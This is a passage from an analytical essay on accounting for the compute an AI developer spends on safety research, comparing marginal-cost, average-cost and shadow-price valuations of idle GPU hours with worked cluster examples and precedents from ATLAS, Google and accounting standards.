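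Google charged for some of its low-priority work. Tirmazi and colleagues compared records from one cluster of about 12,000 machines in May 2011 with records from eight clusters of about the same size in May 2019. By 2019, much of the work had moved from the free tier to the batch tier, which then used about 20% of capacity. They don't say whether the charges were related to the move. But the low batch price shows that a company can assign interruptible computing a small value above zero.

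ATLAS accepted inconvenient terms to use idle time on the Titan supercomputer. About 10% of Titan's capacity went unused every year, an average of 30,000 processor cores. From November 2015, ATLAS ran only in these gaps, at the lowest priority and with no allocation of computing time. The gaps that Oleynik and colleagues measured averaged 691 nodes for 126 minutes. A node took about 105 minutes to simulate a batch of 100 particle events, so the job brokers did not use shorter gaps.

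Between January 2016 and February 2017, ATLAS recovered 51.4 million core-hours in this way (a core-hour is one processor core for one hour), or 18% of the core-hours available in the gaps. The monthly figure ranged from 7.8% to 30.9% and rose markedly after the team increased the number of brokers from 4 to 20. ATLAS still left more than four-fifths of the spare time unused, so its simulations were far from needing dedicated capacity.

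Titan's scheduler used backfill, and the brokers sized their jobs to fit the gaps. This avoids most of the hand-back delay that Runway's system has, but leaves short gaps empty. ATLAS also had spare capacity at its own computing sites. Wu (2018), in *Using ATLAS@Home to exploit extra CPU from busy grid sites*, reports that none of the several sites checked was using its processors fully.

### Objections

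If the same gaps appear every month, the developer knew about them when it ordered the chips. Gaps make up a sixth of the example cluster's practical capacity, which seems too large and predictable a share to count as leftover.

Spare capacity can be predictable without having been bought for safety research, however. The owner of a beach hotel knows that rooms will be empty in January but built them for August. Similarly, a developer may need 900,000 hours of capacity for the busiest days of reserved work, and running safety jobs in the quiet periods then adds nothing to the size of the cluster. This argument holds only if reserved jobs use all the chips at their peak, which the developer can check in the scheduler's logs. If they never use more than 95%, the last 5% is there for another reason, which could be insurance against a surge in demand. But if the developer keeps renewing the contract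 for those chips because safety jobs use them, it is buying them for safety research. They cost $90,000 a month, eighteen times as much as the electricity for the gap jobs.

A low price can also create demand that later requires more capacity. Henri Lepage investigated such a case for the French Ministry of Industry in 1988. The state power company, Electricité de France (EDF), was accused of underpricing electricity to households to get them to install electric heating. EDF replied that its nuclear building programme had left it with excess capacity, so marginal-cost pricing required low prices.

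Both sides could have been partly right. Existing capacity is cheap to use, but a household that installs electric heaters will run them for years, mostly in winter. French electricity demand in 2009 peaked at 7 p.m. on a February day, according to Joskow and Léautier. A safety team with nearly free gap hours could similarly hire people and design projects around those hours, then ask for reserved chips when fewer are available.

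The marginal rule can account for this if the developer counts chip purchases as well as electricity. Suppose it orders 2% more capacity than it otherwise would because it expects safety jobs to fill the gaps. The extra chips cost $36,000 a month. With electricity, the gap jobs cost $41,000 a month, or 82 cents an hour, which is eight times the original figure but less than half the $2 average cost of an hour of capacity. It is hard to prove what the developer would have ordered otherwise. A planning document that lists gap work among the reasons for an order would be good evidence. Without one, an outsider would have to rely mostly on the company's word.

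Running work in gaps can also reduce the number of machines a developer buys. Borg allocates more computing capacity to jobs than its machines have, because most jobs use less than they request. Tirmazi and colleagues found that this let Google fit more work on a fixed number of machines and buy fewer new ones. If a developer moves safety evaluations from reserved chips into gaps and orders fewer chips as a result, the move saves money, and valuing the gap time at even ten cents an hour would overstate what the move added to spending.

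The objection that near-zero values hide real research is harder to answer. ATLAS completed about 2.25 million simulation jobs on Titan, covering 225 million events, or roughly 3.5% of all it simulated in that period. Those events were as useful to physicists as events simulated on machines that ATLAS paid for. Likewise, the discovery of a dangerous behaviour is just as important when the experiment ran on spare chips and used only $40 of electricity.

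A defender of the marginal rule can reply that cost does not measure results. Oleynik and colleagues reported ATLAS's work in core-hours, jobs and events, and a developer could report 50,000 gap hours and a list of completed evaluations alongside the $5,000. This works if readers see all the figures. If the public sees only a single figure for share of spending, research done in gaps adds almost nothing to it, and a developer gets hardly any credit for making spare chips easy for its safety researchers to use.

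Valuing spare hours at marginal cost also makes the figure hard to inflate. At $2 an hour, a developer could add $200,000 to its reported safety investment by filling the example's remaining 100,000 unused hours with unneeded evaluations. At ten cents an hour, those evaluations would add only $10,000, and the developer would actually have spent that money.

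## The case for average cost at practical capacity

The marginal rule charges nearly all of the example cluster's $1.8 million to the reserved jobs, because the developer would have paid for the chips even without the gap jobs. Management accountants can instead work out what an hour of capacity costs to supply, charge each job for the hours it used, and show the cost of unused hours separately. A gap hour in the example then costs $2, the same as a reserved hour and twenty times its value under the marginal rule.

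### Time-driven costing

In *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing*, Kaplan and Anderson (2004) proposed the method as a simpler form of activity-based costing, which companies use to trace overheads such as scheduling and inspection to the products that need them. Companies using the older form asked employees to estimate how they divided their time. According to Martin's *The innovation of time-driven activity-based costing*, 700 employees at the brokerage Charles Schwab submitted estimates every month and 14 people worked full time on the results. The time-driven system needs two people to maintain it.

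Kaplan and Anderson's example is a customer service department that costs $560,000 a quarter. Martin, in *Time-driven activity based costing*, gives the steps:

1. Managers estimate the department's practical capacity. It has 28 employees, each at work for 31,680 minutes a quarter. Counting about 80% of that as productive time gives 25,000 minutes each, or 700,000 in total.
2. They divide the cost by the capacity. $560,000 over 700,000 minutes is $0.80 a minute, the capacity cost rate.
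3. They estimate how long each task takes: 8 minutes to process an order, 44 to handle an inquiry and 50 to check a customer's credit.
4. They multiply each time by the rate, so an order costs $6.40, an inquiry $35.20 and a credit check $40.

At the end of the quarter, they charge each kind of work for the number of tasks the department completed.

| Work done in the quarter | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
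| 51,000 orders | 408,000 | $326,400 |
| 1,150 inquiries | 50,600 | $40,480 |
| 2,700 credit checks | 135,000 | $108,000 |
| Unused time | 106,400 | $85,120 |
| Total supplied | 700,000 | $560,000 |

The survey method misses unused time. In the example, employees report spending 70% of their time on orders, 10% on inquiries and 20% on credit checks, which adds up to 100%. An order then costs $8 instead of $6.40. Martin calculates that the survey rates would assign $574,960 to the quarter's work, more than the department's total cost, even though 15% of its time went unused.

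Estimating task times is a weak point of the method in offices. Tanış and Özyapıcı (2012), in *The Measurement and Management of Unused Capacity*, note that when nobody can observe the work directly, the estimates come from the people doing it. Nobody needs to estimate these times on a cluster, because the scheduler records how long each job held each chip.

The separate line for unused time goes back to a 1992 article by Robin Cooper and Kaplan. Meister (2003), in *Activity-based systems*, summarises their argument, which starts from an identity:

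capacity supplied = capacity used + capacity unused.

The identity holds in hours and in money. In Cooper and Kaplan's example, ten employees each earn $2,500 a month and can each process 125 purchase orders, so an order costs $20. If they process 1,000 orders in a month instead of the possible 1,250, the orders cost $20,000 and the unused capacity costs $5,000.

The company pays $25,000 whether or not it takes an extra order, so under the marginal rule the order costs nothing. Cooper and Kaplan accept that their figures do not predict short-run spending, but they reply that costs like these stay fixed only if managers do nothing about the unused capacity. Managers who see $5,000 of unused capacity every month can move two of the ten employees to other work. Similarly, a developer can order fewer chips when its contracts end.

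### The example cluster at $2 an hour

The cluster's committed cost of $1,800,000, divided by its practical capacity of 900,000 GPU-hours, gives a capacity cost rate of $2.00 per GPU-hour.

| Use of the cluster, one month | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reserved capability jobs | 720,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Reserved safety jobs | 30,000 | $60,000 |
| Preemptible safety jobs | 50,000 | $100,000 |
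| Unused capacity | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| Practical capacity | 900,000 | $1,800,000 |

The 80,000 hours of safety research cost $160,000. The table adds up to the developer's actual bill, so an auditor can check it against the invoices and the scheduler's logs.

It also shows where the gap hours came from. Without the preemptible jobs, unused capacity would have cost $300,000. The jobs moved $100,000 of that to safety and did not change the capability line. A reader who sees only the $160,000 might conclude that the developer spent an extra $100,000 on safety, but the drop in the unused capacity line shows that it didn't.

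### Dividing by the hours used

A developer could instead divide the $1.8 million by the hours that jobs used. This would need no estimate of practical capacity and would leave no cost unexplained, but each team's reported cost would depend on how many hours the other teams used.

Reserved jobs alone use 750,000 hours, which makes the rate $2.40 an hour. Adding the gap jobs raises total use to 800,000 hours and lowers the rate to $2.25.

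| | Without gap jobs | With gap jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Cost divided by hours used** | | |
| Rate per GPU-hour | $2.40 | $2.25 |
| Safety | $72,000 | $180,000 |
| Capability | $1,728,000 | $1,620,000 |
| **Cost divided by practical capacity** | | |
| Rate per GPU-hour | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Safety | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Capability | $1,440,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Unused | $300,000 | $200,000 |

When the developer divides by hours used, the gap jobs raise reported safety cost by $108,000 and lower reported capability cost by the same amount. Capability teams used 720,000 hours in both cases, and the developer's committed spending did not change. A reader could easily mistake the result for a transfer of money from capability research to safety.

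Reported safety cost can also rise when safety teams' usage hasn't changed. If capability jobs fell from 720,000 hours to 520,000 and safety jobs stayed at 80,000, the cost per hour used would rise from $2.25 to $3.00. Reported safety cost would rise from $180,000 to $240,000 because other teams used fewer hours. With a rate based on practical capacity, it would stay at $160,000, and the extra idle time would be reported as unused capacity.

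Masschelein's *Cost Accounting and Production Capacity* shows how large the difference can be in a factory. A finishing machine at Lehigh Steel, an American steelmaker, cost $2.93 million to own, maintain and power. The company used it for 4.06 million minutes, but Masschelein puts its practical capacity at 7.02 million. Dividing the cost by minutes used gives $0.72 a minute, and dividing it by practical capacity gives $0.42. The higher rate charges products for all the machine's idle time. If the company made less of one product, the finishing cost of the others would rise, even though nothing about making them had changed. The lower rate leaves $1.24 million unassigned to products, so managers can see the cost of unused capacity.

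Companies have raised their cost rates under pressure to keep idle capacity out of their reports. A Hewlett-Packard division at Queensferry used activity-based costs to help engineers design cheaper products and to monitor production performance. When a customer postponed a major contract and output dropped, the division raised its rates so that its reports would not show a large shortfall (Cooper and Kaplan's case, as Meister summarises it). The engineers then designed products around costs that reflected the postponed contract.

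If a company bills its teams at such a rate, it can start what accountants call a death spiral. Suppose reserved jobs use 750,000 hours of the example cluster at $2.40 each, nobody runs gap jobs, and teams may also rent chips outside the company for $2.50. One team that uses 50,000 hours leaves because it needs a different kind of chip, and the rate for everyone else rises to $2.57. A second team, which uses 100,000 hours, then leaves for the cheaper outside chips. This pushes the rate to $3.00, which gives more teams a reason to leave. The second team saves about $7,000 on its internal bill, but the company pays $250,000 in outside rent and still owes $1.8 million for its own cluster.

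A rate based on practical capacity would have stayed at $2.00, so the second team would have had no reason to leave. But charging teams that rate can still discourage them from using spare chips. The University of Regina's *Summary of Service Department Cost Allocation Methods and Dysfunctional Incentives* (2023) describes a university that charged departments about $50 to use classroom computer equipment for anything except teaching, though the only extra cost was wear on a projector bulb. Many departments refused to pay, and the equipment sat idle while professors used an overhead projector. A developer can avoid this by letting its safety teams use gap hours for free and applying the $2.00 rate only in its reports.

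### How to set practical capacity

The developer itself estimates the 900,000 hours of practical capacity behind the $2 rate. Kaplan and Anderson allow managers to assume that practical capacity is 80% to 85% of theoretical capacity, since they want a figure that is roughly right. For the example cluster, this would give 800,000 to 850,000 hours and a rate between $2.12 and $2.25. At 800,000 hours, practical capacity equals the hours used, so the report would no longer show the $200,000 of unused capacity.

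*Brush Wellman, Inc. v. Commissioner*, a 1982 US Tax Court case, describes a more careful method. The manufacturer used engineering studies to find how much each part of its operation could produce running continuously at peak efficiency, then subtracted the downtime it expected from ordinary stoppages such as breakdowns. A developer could do the same using its repair and maintenance records.

The developer has more discretion over what counts as a spare. If it classified its 100,000 unused hours as spares, practical capacity would fall to 800,000 hours and the reported cost of safety would rise from $160,000 to $180,000, even though nothing on the cluster had changed. Reporting theoretical capacity and each deduction from it would make this reclassification visible.

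A single rate can also hide differences between chips. The Management And Accounting Web, an online collection of accounting material, lists as one flaw of practical capacity that the totals hide the use and cost of individual components. Suppose half of the example cluster's practical capacity comes from old chips that cost $1 an hour and half from new chips that cost $3. The average is still $2. If all the safety jobs run on old chips, as much of the OpenAI Superalignment team's work reportedly did, the capacity they use costs $80,000, but the average rate gives $160,000. Separate rates for each type of chip would fix this, and the scheduler already records which chips a job used.

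### Who should bear the cost of idle chips

The 150,000 hours that reserved jobs leave empty cost $300,000. An accountant has to decide who bears the $100,000 for the hours that safety jobs fill and the $200,000 for the rest.

One answer is to charge the cost of capacity to the work the developer bought it for. *A Framework for Unused Capacity* (2021) notes that companies plan some excess capacity strategically, to allow for growth or a larger market share. If the developer bought all 150,000 hours to cover surges in capability work, capability research should be charged the whole $300,000, even for hours when safety jobs ran. Reported safety cost would then fall to the $60,000 for reserved jobs plus a little electricity, so applying this principle strictly leads back to the marginal rule.

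The case for average cost therefore depends on charging by use. Under Cooper and Kaplan's identity, an hour stops being unused once a job runs in it, whatever the developer bought the chip for. Use is also easier to establish than purpose, because logs record who used a chip, while planners may have had several purposes for it and recorded none of them. But charging by use can make a safety team bear the cost of chips that the company would have bought anyway.

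Charging teams by use leaves the $200,000 cost of unused hours unassigned. The developer could assign it to capability research if surges in that work explain the unused hours, or treat it as a general cost of the month. Treating it as a general cost does not distort any team's figures, but it gives no team much reason to reduce it.

Jobs that fill part of a gap should not be charged for all of it. Spreading the full $300,000 over the 50,000 gap hours used would make each one cost $6, three times as much as a reserved hour. If safety teams then filled another 50,000 hours, the price would drop to $3, so the hourly charge would be highest when they used the spare chips least.

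Some idle capacity is also unavoidable. Tanış and Özyapıcı distinguish "real" unused capacity, which a company could get rid of, from "compulsory" unused capacity, which it needs to keep a service open. In their example, a hotel has ten receptionists, who can supply 114,240 minutes of work a month after breaks and training. Guests need only 33,600 minutes, which three receptionists could cover. But keeping the desk staffed day and night takes at least 43,200 minutes, so the hotel needs a fourth receptionist, part of whose idle time is compulsory.

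The timing of idle hours matters too. In another of their examples, a company has 10,000 unused minutes on its first shift and 12,000 on its second, and one employee can supply 11,000. The company can spare only one employee, from the second shift, even though the unused minutes add up to the time of two.

The 100,000 unused hours in the example cluster equal about 139 chips idle for a 30-day month. If reserved jobs need every chip on some afternoons, the developer can't give up any of them. The $200,000 is then a cost of meeting the afternoon peak, not waste. Masschelein recommends comparing the cost of spare capacity with its benefits, such as being able to meet a surge in demand.

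### Accounting standards on idle plant

Standard-setters have dealt with a similar problem in factories, where a manufacturer has to decide how much of its fixed cost belongs to the goods it makes. Under the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories* (IAS 2), the manufacturer allocates fixed production costs based on "normal capacity", the output it expects on average over several periods or seasons in normal circumstances, after allowing for planned maintenance. Low production or idle plant must not increase the fixed cost allocated to each unit. The manufacturer records any unallocated costs as an expense of the period.

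The American rule, ASC 330, is very similar. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB, 2004) announced a change that brought US treatment of idle facilities closer to the international standard. KPMG's *Inventory* (2025) reproduces the current text, which treats normal capacity as a range because some variation in production is expected. Companies must judge when production is abnormally low, for example because of a large drop in demand, a shortage of materials or an unplanned shutdown.

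If the example cluster were a factory that normally ran for 800,000 hours a month, its rate under these rules would be $2.25 an hour. In an abnormally poor month with 600,000 hours of use, the rate would stay the same, so the company would assign $1,350,000 to jobs and record the remaining $450,000 as an expense of the month. In an abnormally busy month with 900,000 hours, the rate would fall to $2.00, because the company must not assign more to jobs than it spent.

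The inventory standards therefore support Kaplan and Anderson's objection to raising unit costs when plant is idle, but not their choice of divisor. Normal capacity already allows for ordinary idleness, so a factory reports no unused capacity in a normal month. Masschelein prefers practical capacity for this reason. A developer that divided by normal capacity would get steadier figures than one that divided by actual use, but would still hide the $200,000.

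These standards apply to research only by analogy. IAS 2 covers goods that a company holds for sale, goods it is producing for sale, and materials it will use up in making goods or providing services. A safety experiment is normally none of these. The standards also have a different purpose, since they determine how much cost a company may carry as an asset until it sells the goods. A developer could borrow their reasoning but not cite them as a rule for valuing gap hours.

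### Procurement rules on idle capacity

The US government reimburses contractors and grant recipients for some of their overheads, so it has rules on idle capacity that apply beyond factories. Section 31.205-17 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Idle facilities and idle capacity costs*, covers contractors, and 2 CFR 200.446 is a parallel rule for federal grants.

Both rules distinguish idle facilities, which are completely unused and exceed current needs, from idle capacity, which is the unused part of a facility that is partly in use. Idle capacity equals what the facility could achieve at full operating time, minus normal interruptions such as repairs, minus actual use. The calculation assumes one working shift unless the facility would normally run for more. For a cluster that runs day and night, idle capacity is close to practical capacity minus hours used, or 100,000 hours in the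 example.

The government generally does not pay for idle facilities unless the holder needs them to handle a fluctuating workload, or they were necessary when acquired and became idle for reasons the holder could not have foreseen. The second exception normally lasts no more than a year. By contrast, the government treats idle capacity as a normal cost of doing business. It will pay for the capacity if it was necessary or originally reasonable, and if the holder could not sensibly have reduced it by renting it out or selling it. Widespread idleness across a whole plant, or a group of similar assets, may count as idle facilities.

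The grant rule applies more directly to AI than the inventory standards do. Its examples of idle costs include computing capacity built to withstand large swings in load, such as consolidated data centres. It also requires recipients who keep idle facilities for a fluctuating workload to divide the cost appropriately among all the programmes that benefit.

It is unclear whether a preemptible safety job benefits in this sense. The job gets some use from the slack by running on it, but the slack exists to protect work that cannot wait, and the scheduler stops the safety job as soon as such work arrives. Capability jobs and customer services get that protection, so there is a stronger case for charging them for the slack.

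Neither rule requires a separate line for unused capacity. The cost of idle capacity enters the contractor's overhead rate, which can change with use, like the rate that rose to $3.00 in the example. This makes sense for reimbursement, because a contractor that keeps spare capacity for legitimate reasons has to recover its cost, but it is a poor model for reporting how much safety research a company did.

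### Allocated cost as a stand-in for congestion

Charging departments for fixed costs may also help a company manage a shared service. Zimmerman gives one reason in *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (1979), which Cohen and Loeb describe in *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation* (1987). People who use a shared service impose costs that are hard to observe, such as worse service, longer waits for other users, and the eventual need to expand. A share of the fixed cost can stand in for these hidden costs, so that managers do not treat the service as free.

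His other answer was that the charge works like a lump-sum tax, leaving managers less to spend on perks. Cohen and Loeb cite the objections that managers who lose income may look for other jobs, and that such a tax need not be related to the size of the shared cost. The argument about hidden costs is more relevant to clusters, where teams compete for chips.

*Cost Allocation and Opportunity Costs* tests that argument with a mathematical model of a service department that has a fixed number of servers. Requests arrive at random, and any request that arrives when all the servers are busy is lost. In this model, the best internal price equals the expected opportunity cost, which equals the value of what one more unit of capacity would produce.

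Whether average cost comes close to that price depends on economies of scale. The model gives the cost of *s* servers as

*C*(*s*) = *a* · *s*^α,

where *a* sets the overall level of cost and α measures how quickly cost grows with size. Differentiating shows that one more server costs about α · *C*(*s*)/*s*, or α times the average cost of a server. A company that has chosen its capacity well keeps adding servers until the last one is worth just what it costs. If α is 0.95 and average cost is $2, the extra unit costs $1.90, so the average is a good guide. If α is 0.2, it costs 40 cents, and the average is far too high. The paper accordingly recommends charging only variable costs when economies of scale are very large.

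AI clusters are probably closer to the first case, because doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the largest part of the bill, even if building and staff costs grow more slowly. *Cost Allocation Revisited* also supports Zimmerman's argument for computer facilities prone to congestion. In its model, a manager must choose the system's size without knowing how much users will want. Cost allocation, combined with anonymous reports from users, leads the company to buy the right amount of capacity and share it efficiently.

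The argument is much weaker for gap hours. In the queueing model, a request holds its server until it finishes, so it can shut out a more valuable one, but a preemptible job gives up its chips when a reserved job needs them. The handover causes some delay, which cost $5,000 in the earlier calculation, or ten cents per gap hour. The preemptible job may also slow down shared storage or displace another preemptible job. With 100,000 hours still unused on the cluster, these costs are unlikely to approach $2 an hour. Zimmerman's reasoning better supports the full rate for gap hours when teams' reliance on spare chips leads the company to buy more of them.

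### A guaranteed hour and an interruptible one

Time-driven costing gives a reserved hour and a gap hour the same value, although only a team with reserved chips can plan when to start and count on keeping them. The $2 rate arguably overstates the value of gap hours because it includes the cost of a guarantee that they lack.

Kaplan and Anderson's method measures the cost of supplying an hour, and a chip costs the same to supply whether or not its user has a guarantee. The guarantee does add a cost, because prompt starts for reserved jobs depend partly on the developer keeping more chips than it needs on an average day. Accounting for this makes only a small difference. If the developer also charged reserved jobs for the $200,000 of unused capacity, each of their 750,000 hours would cost $2.27, while a gap hour would still cost $2.00.

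A larger discount would require valuing the two kinds of hour separately. Under IAS 2, if a process makes several products at once and the company cannot identify the cost of each separately, it divides the joint cost on a rational and consistent basis, such as the products' relative sales values. Google charges less internally for batch jobs than for production jobs, which shows that a company can price computing according to its guarantees.

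If a gap hour in the example were worth 40% of a reserved hour, the 50,000 gap hours would count as 20,000 reserved hours. Dividing the $1.6 million cost of used capacity by 770,000 weighted hours gives about $2.08 for a reserved hour and 83 cents for a gap hour. Safety research would cost about $104,000 instead of $160,000, and capability research would cost about $56,000 more.

The 40% weight is invented, and a developer would have trouble finding a reliable figure because its own gap hours have no sales price. Raising the weight to 50% would add nearly $10,000 to reported safety cost, so a company that wanted to report more could choose a generous weight. The flat $2 rate probably overstates what a gap hour is worth to a safety team, but it doesn't require the developer to choose a discount.

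## The case for the shadow price of scarce compute

A chip priced at $2 an hour costs a safety team the same at 3 a.m., when many chips may be idle, as at 3 p.m., when other teams are queuing for it. Operations researchers would value the two hours differently, based on what else the cluster could have done with each. They would use the shadow price, which is the gain from having one more unit of a limited resource. The shadow price of a chip-hour can be zero at night and several times the average cost in the afternoon.

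### A small scheduling problem

A hypothetical cluster of 100 chips runs for one hour in the afternoon and one hour at night. Three jobs could use the chips. The values are what each GPU-hour is worth to the company, minus the cost of electricity.

| Job | Period | GPU-hours wanted | Value per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training tests | Afternoon | 70 | $9 |
| Product evaluation | Afternoon | 50 | $6 |
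| Data cleaning | Night | 60 | $2 |

Suppose the scheduler can run part of a job. The best afternoon schedule runs all the training tests and 30 hours of the product evaluation, for a total value of $810. The other 20 hours of evaluation have to wait. With one more chip, the company could run another hour of evaluation and gain $6, so the afternoon's shadow price is $6. At night, 40 chips are already idle and one more would add nothing, so the shadow price is zero.

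In general, the problem is to

maximise Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, subject to Σⱼ *a*ⱼₜ*x*ⱼ ≤ *K*ₜ in every period *t*, with each *x*ⱼ between 0 and 1.

Here *x*ⱼ is the fraction of job *j* that runs, *v*ⱼ is the value of the whole job, *a*ⱼₜ is the number of GPU-hours it needs in period *t*, and *K*ₜ is the number available. The shadow price λₜ is the rate at which the best total value rises as *K*ₜ rises. At the best schedule,

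λₜ × (*K*ₜ − hours used in period *t*) = 0.

The shadow price is zero whenever chips are left over, and can be positive only when jobs use every chip. Multiplying a job's hours in each period by that period's shadow price and adding the results gives a threshold for the job's value. The job runs in full if it is worth more than this threshold and does not run if it is worth less.

A safety evaluation that needs ten GPU-hours displaces nothing at night, so it costs only electricity, as it would under the marginal rule. In the afternoon it displaces ten GPU-hours of product evaluation and costs the company $60, three times the $20 it would be charged at the average cost of $2 per GPU-hour.

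Displaced jobs often run later, which lowers the shadow price. If the product evaluation were still worth $5 an hour at night, the company would run the remaining 20 hours then. An extra afternoon chip would only bring one of those hours forward, for a gain of $1. The shadow price would then be the cost of the delay, not the full value of the delayed job. But on a cluster that is full day and night, each delayed job delays another until some job never runs.

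### The example cluster at $6 an hour

Suppose the shadow price in the main example is $6 whenever a waiting job could have used the chips, and zero otherwise. Of the 50,000 gap hours, 40,000 displaced no other job. The other 10,000 delayed a lower-priority job that could have run in the same gap. Other jobs were also waiting for the chips held by reserved safety jobs.

| Safety research, one month | GPU-hours | Value per GPU-hour | Total |
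|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap hours that displaced nothing | 40,000 | $0.10 | $4,000 |
| Gap hours that delayed a waiting job | 10,000 | $6.00 | $60,000 |
| Reserved hours | 30,000 | $6.00 | $180,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | | $244,000 |

The total is about 50% more than the $160,000 at average cost. But the gap hours account for only $64,000 of it, compared with $100,000 at average cost and $5,000 under the marginal rule. Nearly all of that $64,000 comes from a fifth of the gap hours, so the result depends heavily on how many gap hours displaced other work.

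*The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that a shadow price already accounts for some costs, and that managers who forget this can make wrong decisions. The $6 here is what a waiting job would have gained after paying for its own electricity, so the safety job's electricity must be added. At ten cents for each of the 40,000 contested hours, which another job could have used, this would raise the total to $248,000. The example ignores this small difference.

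The treatment of reserved hours matters more. In the small scheduling problem, each period has a single price, so if any chips are idle, the price is zero for reserved chips too. The main example prices reserved chips at $6 and idle ones at zero. Both prices can be right if the idle hours and the reserved hours fall in different periods, or if the idle chips are scattered over many nodes and the waiting jobs need whole nodes. If a third of the reserved safety hours had run while usable chips stood idle, those hours would not have been scarce, even though they were reserved. They would cost $1,000 instead of $60,000, and the total would fall to $185,000.

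### Shadow prices and average cost

Suppose a developer can buy any amount of capacity at $2 per GPU-hour. A new chip is available in quiet hours as well as busy ones, so its value is the sum of the shadow prices over all its hours. The developer should keep buying until that sum falls to the cost of the chip. Dividing both by the number of hours gives

average of λₜ over all hours = capacity cost rate.

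This is Boiteux's condition from peak-load pricing, with the shadow price taking the place of price minus running cost.

The example cluster is far from this balance. Its 750,000 reserved hours and 10,000 of its gap hours are worth $6 each, and the remaining 140,000 hours of practical capacity have a shadow price of zero. The average value per hour is about $5.07 ($4,560,000 / 900,000). Another 1,000 GPU-hours, spread over the month like the existing ones, would cost $2,000 and add about $5,070 of value. A developer in this position should want more chips but probably cannot get them fast enough.

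Anthropic may be in a similar position. Gan cites statements in its IPO filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, and that the company commits to most of its compute years at a time, well before using it. This is despite compute spending growing fourfold each year, by You's estimate. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers, so the wait for chips and data centres may matter more.

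But a high average in one month does not prove a shortage. The condition applies over the whole life of the chips, and a busy month at $5.07 could offset several quiet ones below $2. The developer may also have overestimated the value of its waiting jobs.

Even a developer with exactly the right number of chips would get different figures from the two rules. For the average to equal $2, each contested hour in the example would have to be worth about $2.37. Safety research would then cost about $99,000, rather than $160,000 at average cost, because only half of its hours were contested, compared with 84% for the cluster as a whole.

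The zero price in quiet periods also depends on the technology. *Neoclassical approach to peak-load pricing* finds that when technology is more flexible than the traditional models assume, users in every period should contribute to the cost of capacity. This could happen on a cluster if night jobs can spread over extra chips and finish sooner. Chips that look spare would then have some value.

### Jobs that need whole blocks of chips

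So far the scheduler could run part of a job, such as three-fifths of a product evaluation. A single price per GPU-hour can give the wrong answer when a training job needs all its chips at once and can't be split this way.

Suppose a cluster has 100 chips and two one-hour jobs that each need 60. The first job is worth $480, or $8 per GPU-hour, and the second is worth $420, or $7 per GPU-hour. Only one fits, so the scheduler runs the first and leaves 40 chips idle. One more chip would add no value, which suggests a shadow price of zero, but 20 more would let the second job run and add $420, or $21 per added chip.

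At a price of zero, both jobs would be worth submitting, but there would not be enough chips to run them both. At $7.50, only the first would be worth submitting, which is the right result. But that price would also exclude a 40-chip safety evaluation worth $3 per GPU-hour, even though it could use the idle chips without displacing anything.

The cost of a safety job also depends on its size. An evaluation on 40 chips costs almost nothing, but one on 41 leaves only 59 chips, so neither large job can run and the company loses $480. If the first job has a reserved claim and the evaluation is preemptible, the scheduler can prevent most of this loss by stopping the evaluation. If neither has priority, using the 41st chip costs the company about $480.

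A developer could avoid the problem by calculating the best schedule twice, with and without the safety jobs, and taking the difference in total value. This gives the opportunity cost even when no single price does, but it requires a value for every job in the queue, which few companies are likely to have.

### Estimating the price

Teams can reveal how much they want computing capacity by bidding for it. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment at Google in which engineering teams received budgets of internal money and could trade processors, memory and disk space with each other and with the company. Each team listed bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same resources in different clusters, and stated the most it would pay for any one of them. It received one whole bundle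 or nothing.

The company set prices with a clock auction. Software started with a low price for each resource in each cluster and added up the bidders' demand. Where demand exceeded supply, it raised the price and added up demand again, until no resource was short. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes.

Google ran six auctions over several months. Prices rose in crowded clusters, and some large teams sold their capacity there and moved to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay, which Stokely and colleagues attribute to the engineering work that moving would have required. Central planners would have had trouble estimating that work for every team. The median gap between winners' bids and the prices they paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1% over three auctions. This shows that teams had learned to predict the price, but they may not have bid what the capacity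 was worth to them.

These prices are only a rough guide to the value of a gap hour. Teams were buying long-term quotas, so the price reflected a cluster's scarcity over a long period, not on a particular afternoon. The auction's starting price was the resource's cost multiplied by a factor that rose with use, so with few bidders the result would mostly reflect Google's formula. Teams also bid with money that managers had given them. If managers doubled every team's budget, prices could double with no change in the work. If they gave a safety team very little, its needs would hardly affect the price.

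Bundles that must be sold whole cause the same trouble in an auction as in a schedule. Stokely and colleagues note that supply and demand rarely match exactly unless someone accepts part of a bundle. With the two 60-chip jobs, the auction price would stop rising just above $7 and leave 40 chips unsold. A market for spare time would be closer to the case of gap hours. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built such a market, *Spawn*, for idle workstations on a network, and used money as a form of priority.

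Queue delays give a more direct estimate of the shadow price. Suppose a safety job holds 200 GPUs for five hours and delays a product evaluation by the same amount. If the delay costs the company $6,000, the shadow price is $6 per GPU-hour. The scheduler's logs record the length of the delay, but a manager has to estimate what it cost. A long queue, even of jobs marked high priority, is weak evidence that delays are expensive, since every job that ran on Ai2's old scheduler had claimed high priority.

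Outside rental prices limit the estimate. Tovey (2020), in *Linear Optimization and Duality*, describes a shadow price as what the owner of a limited resource would pay for another unit. If a developer's shadow price were $6 and it could rent equally good chips for $2.50, it would rent more until the two prices met. A lasting shadow price of $6 therefore means outside chips are unavailable or poor substitutes, perhaps because the work involves secret model weights that the company will not send elsewhere. A developer that could resell idle hours would also have a price for quiet periods.

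Pricing compute by the customer revenue lost can give much higher figures. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it earned about $1.72 for each dollar of compute. If less than a third of that compute served customers, as Downing reports for the first half of the year, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in more than $5. At the example's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the lost revenue would be over $10 per GPU-hour.

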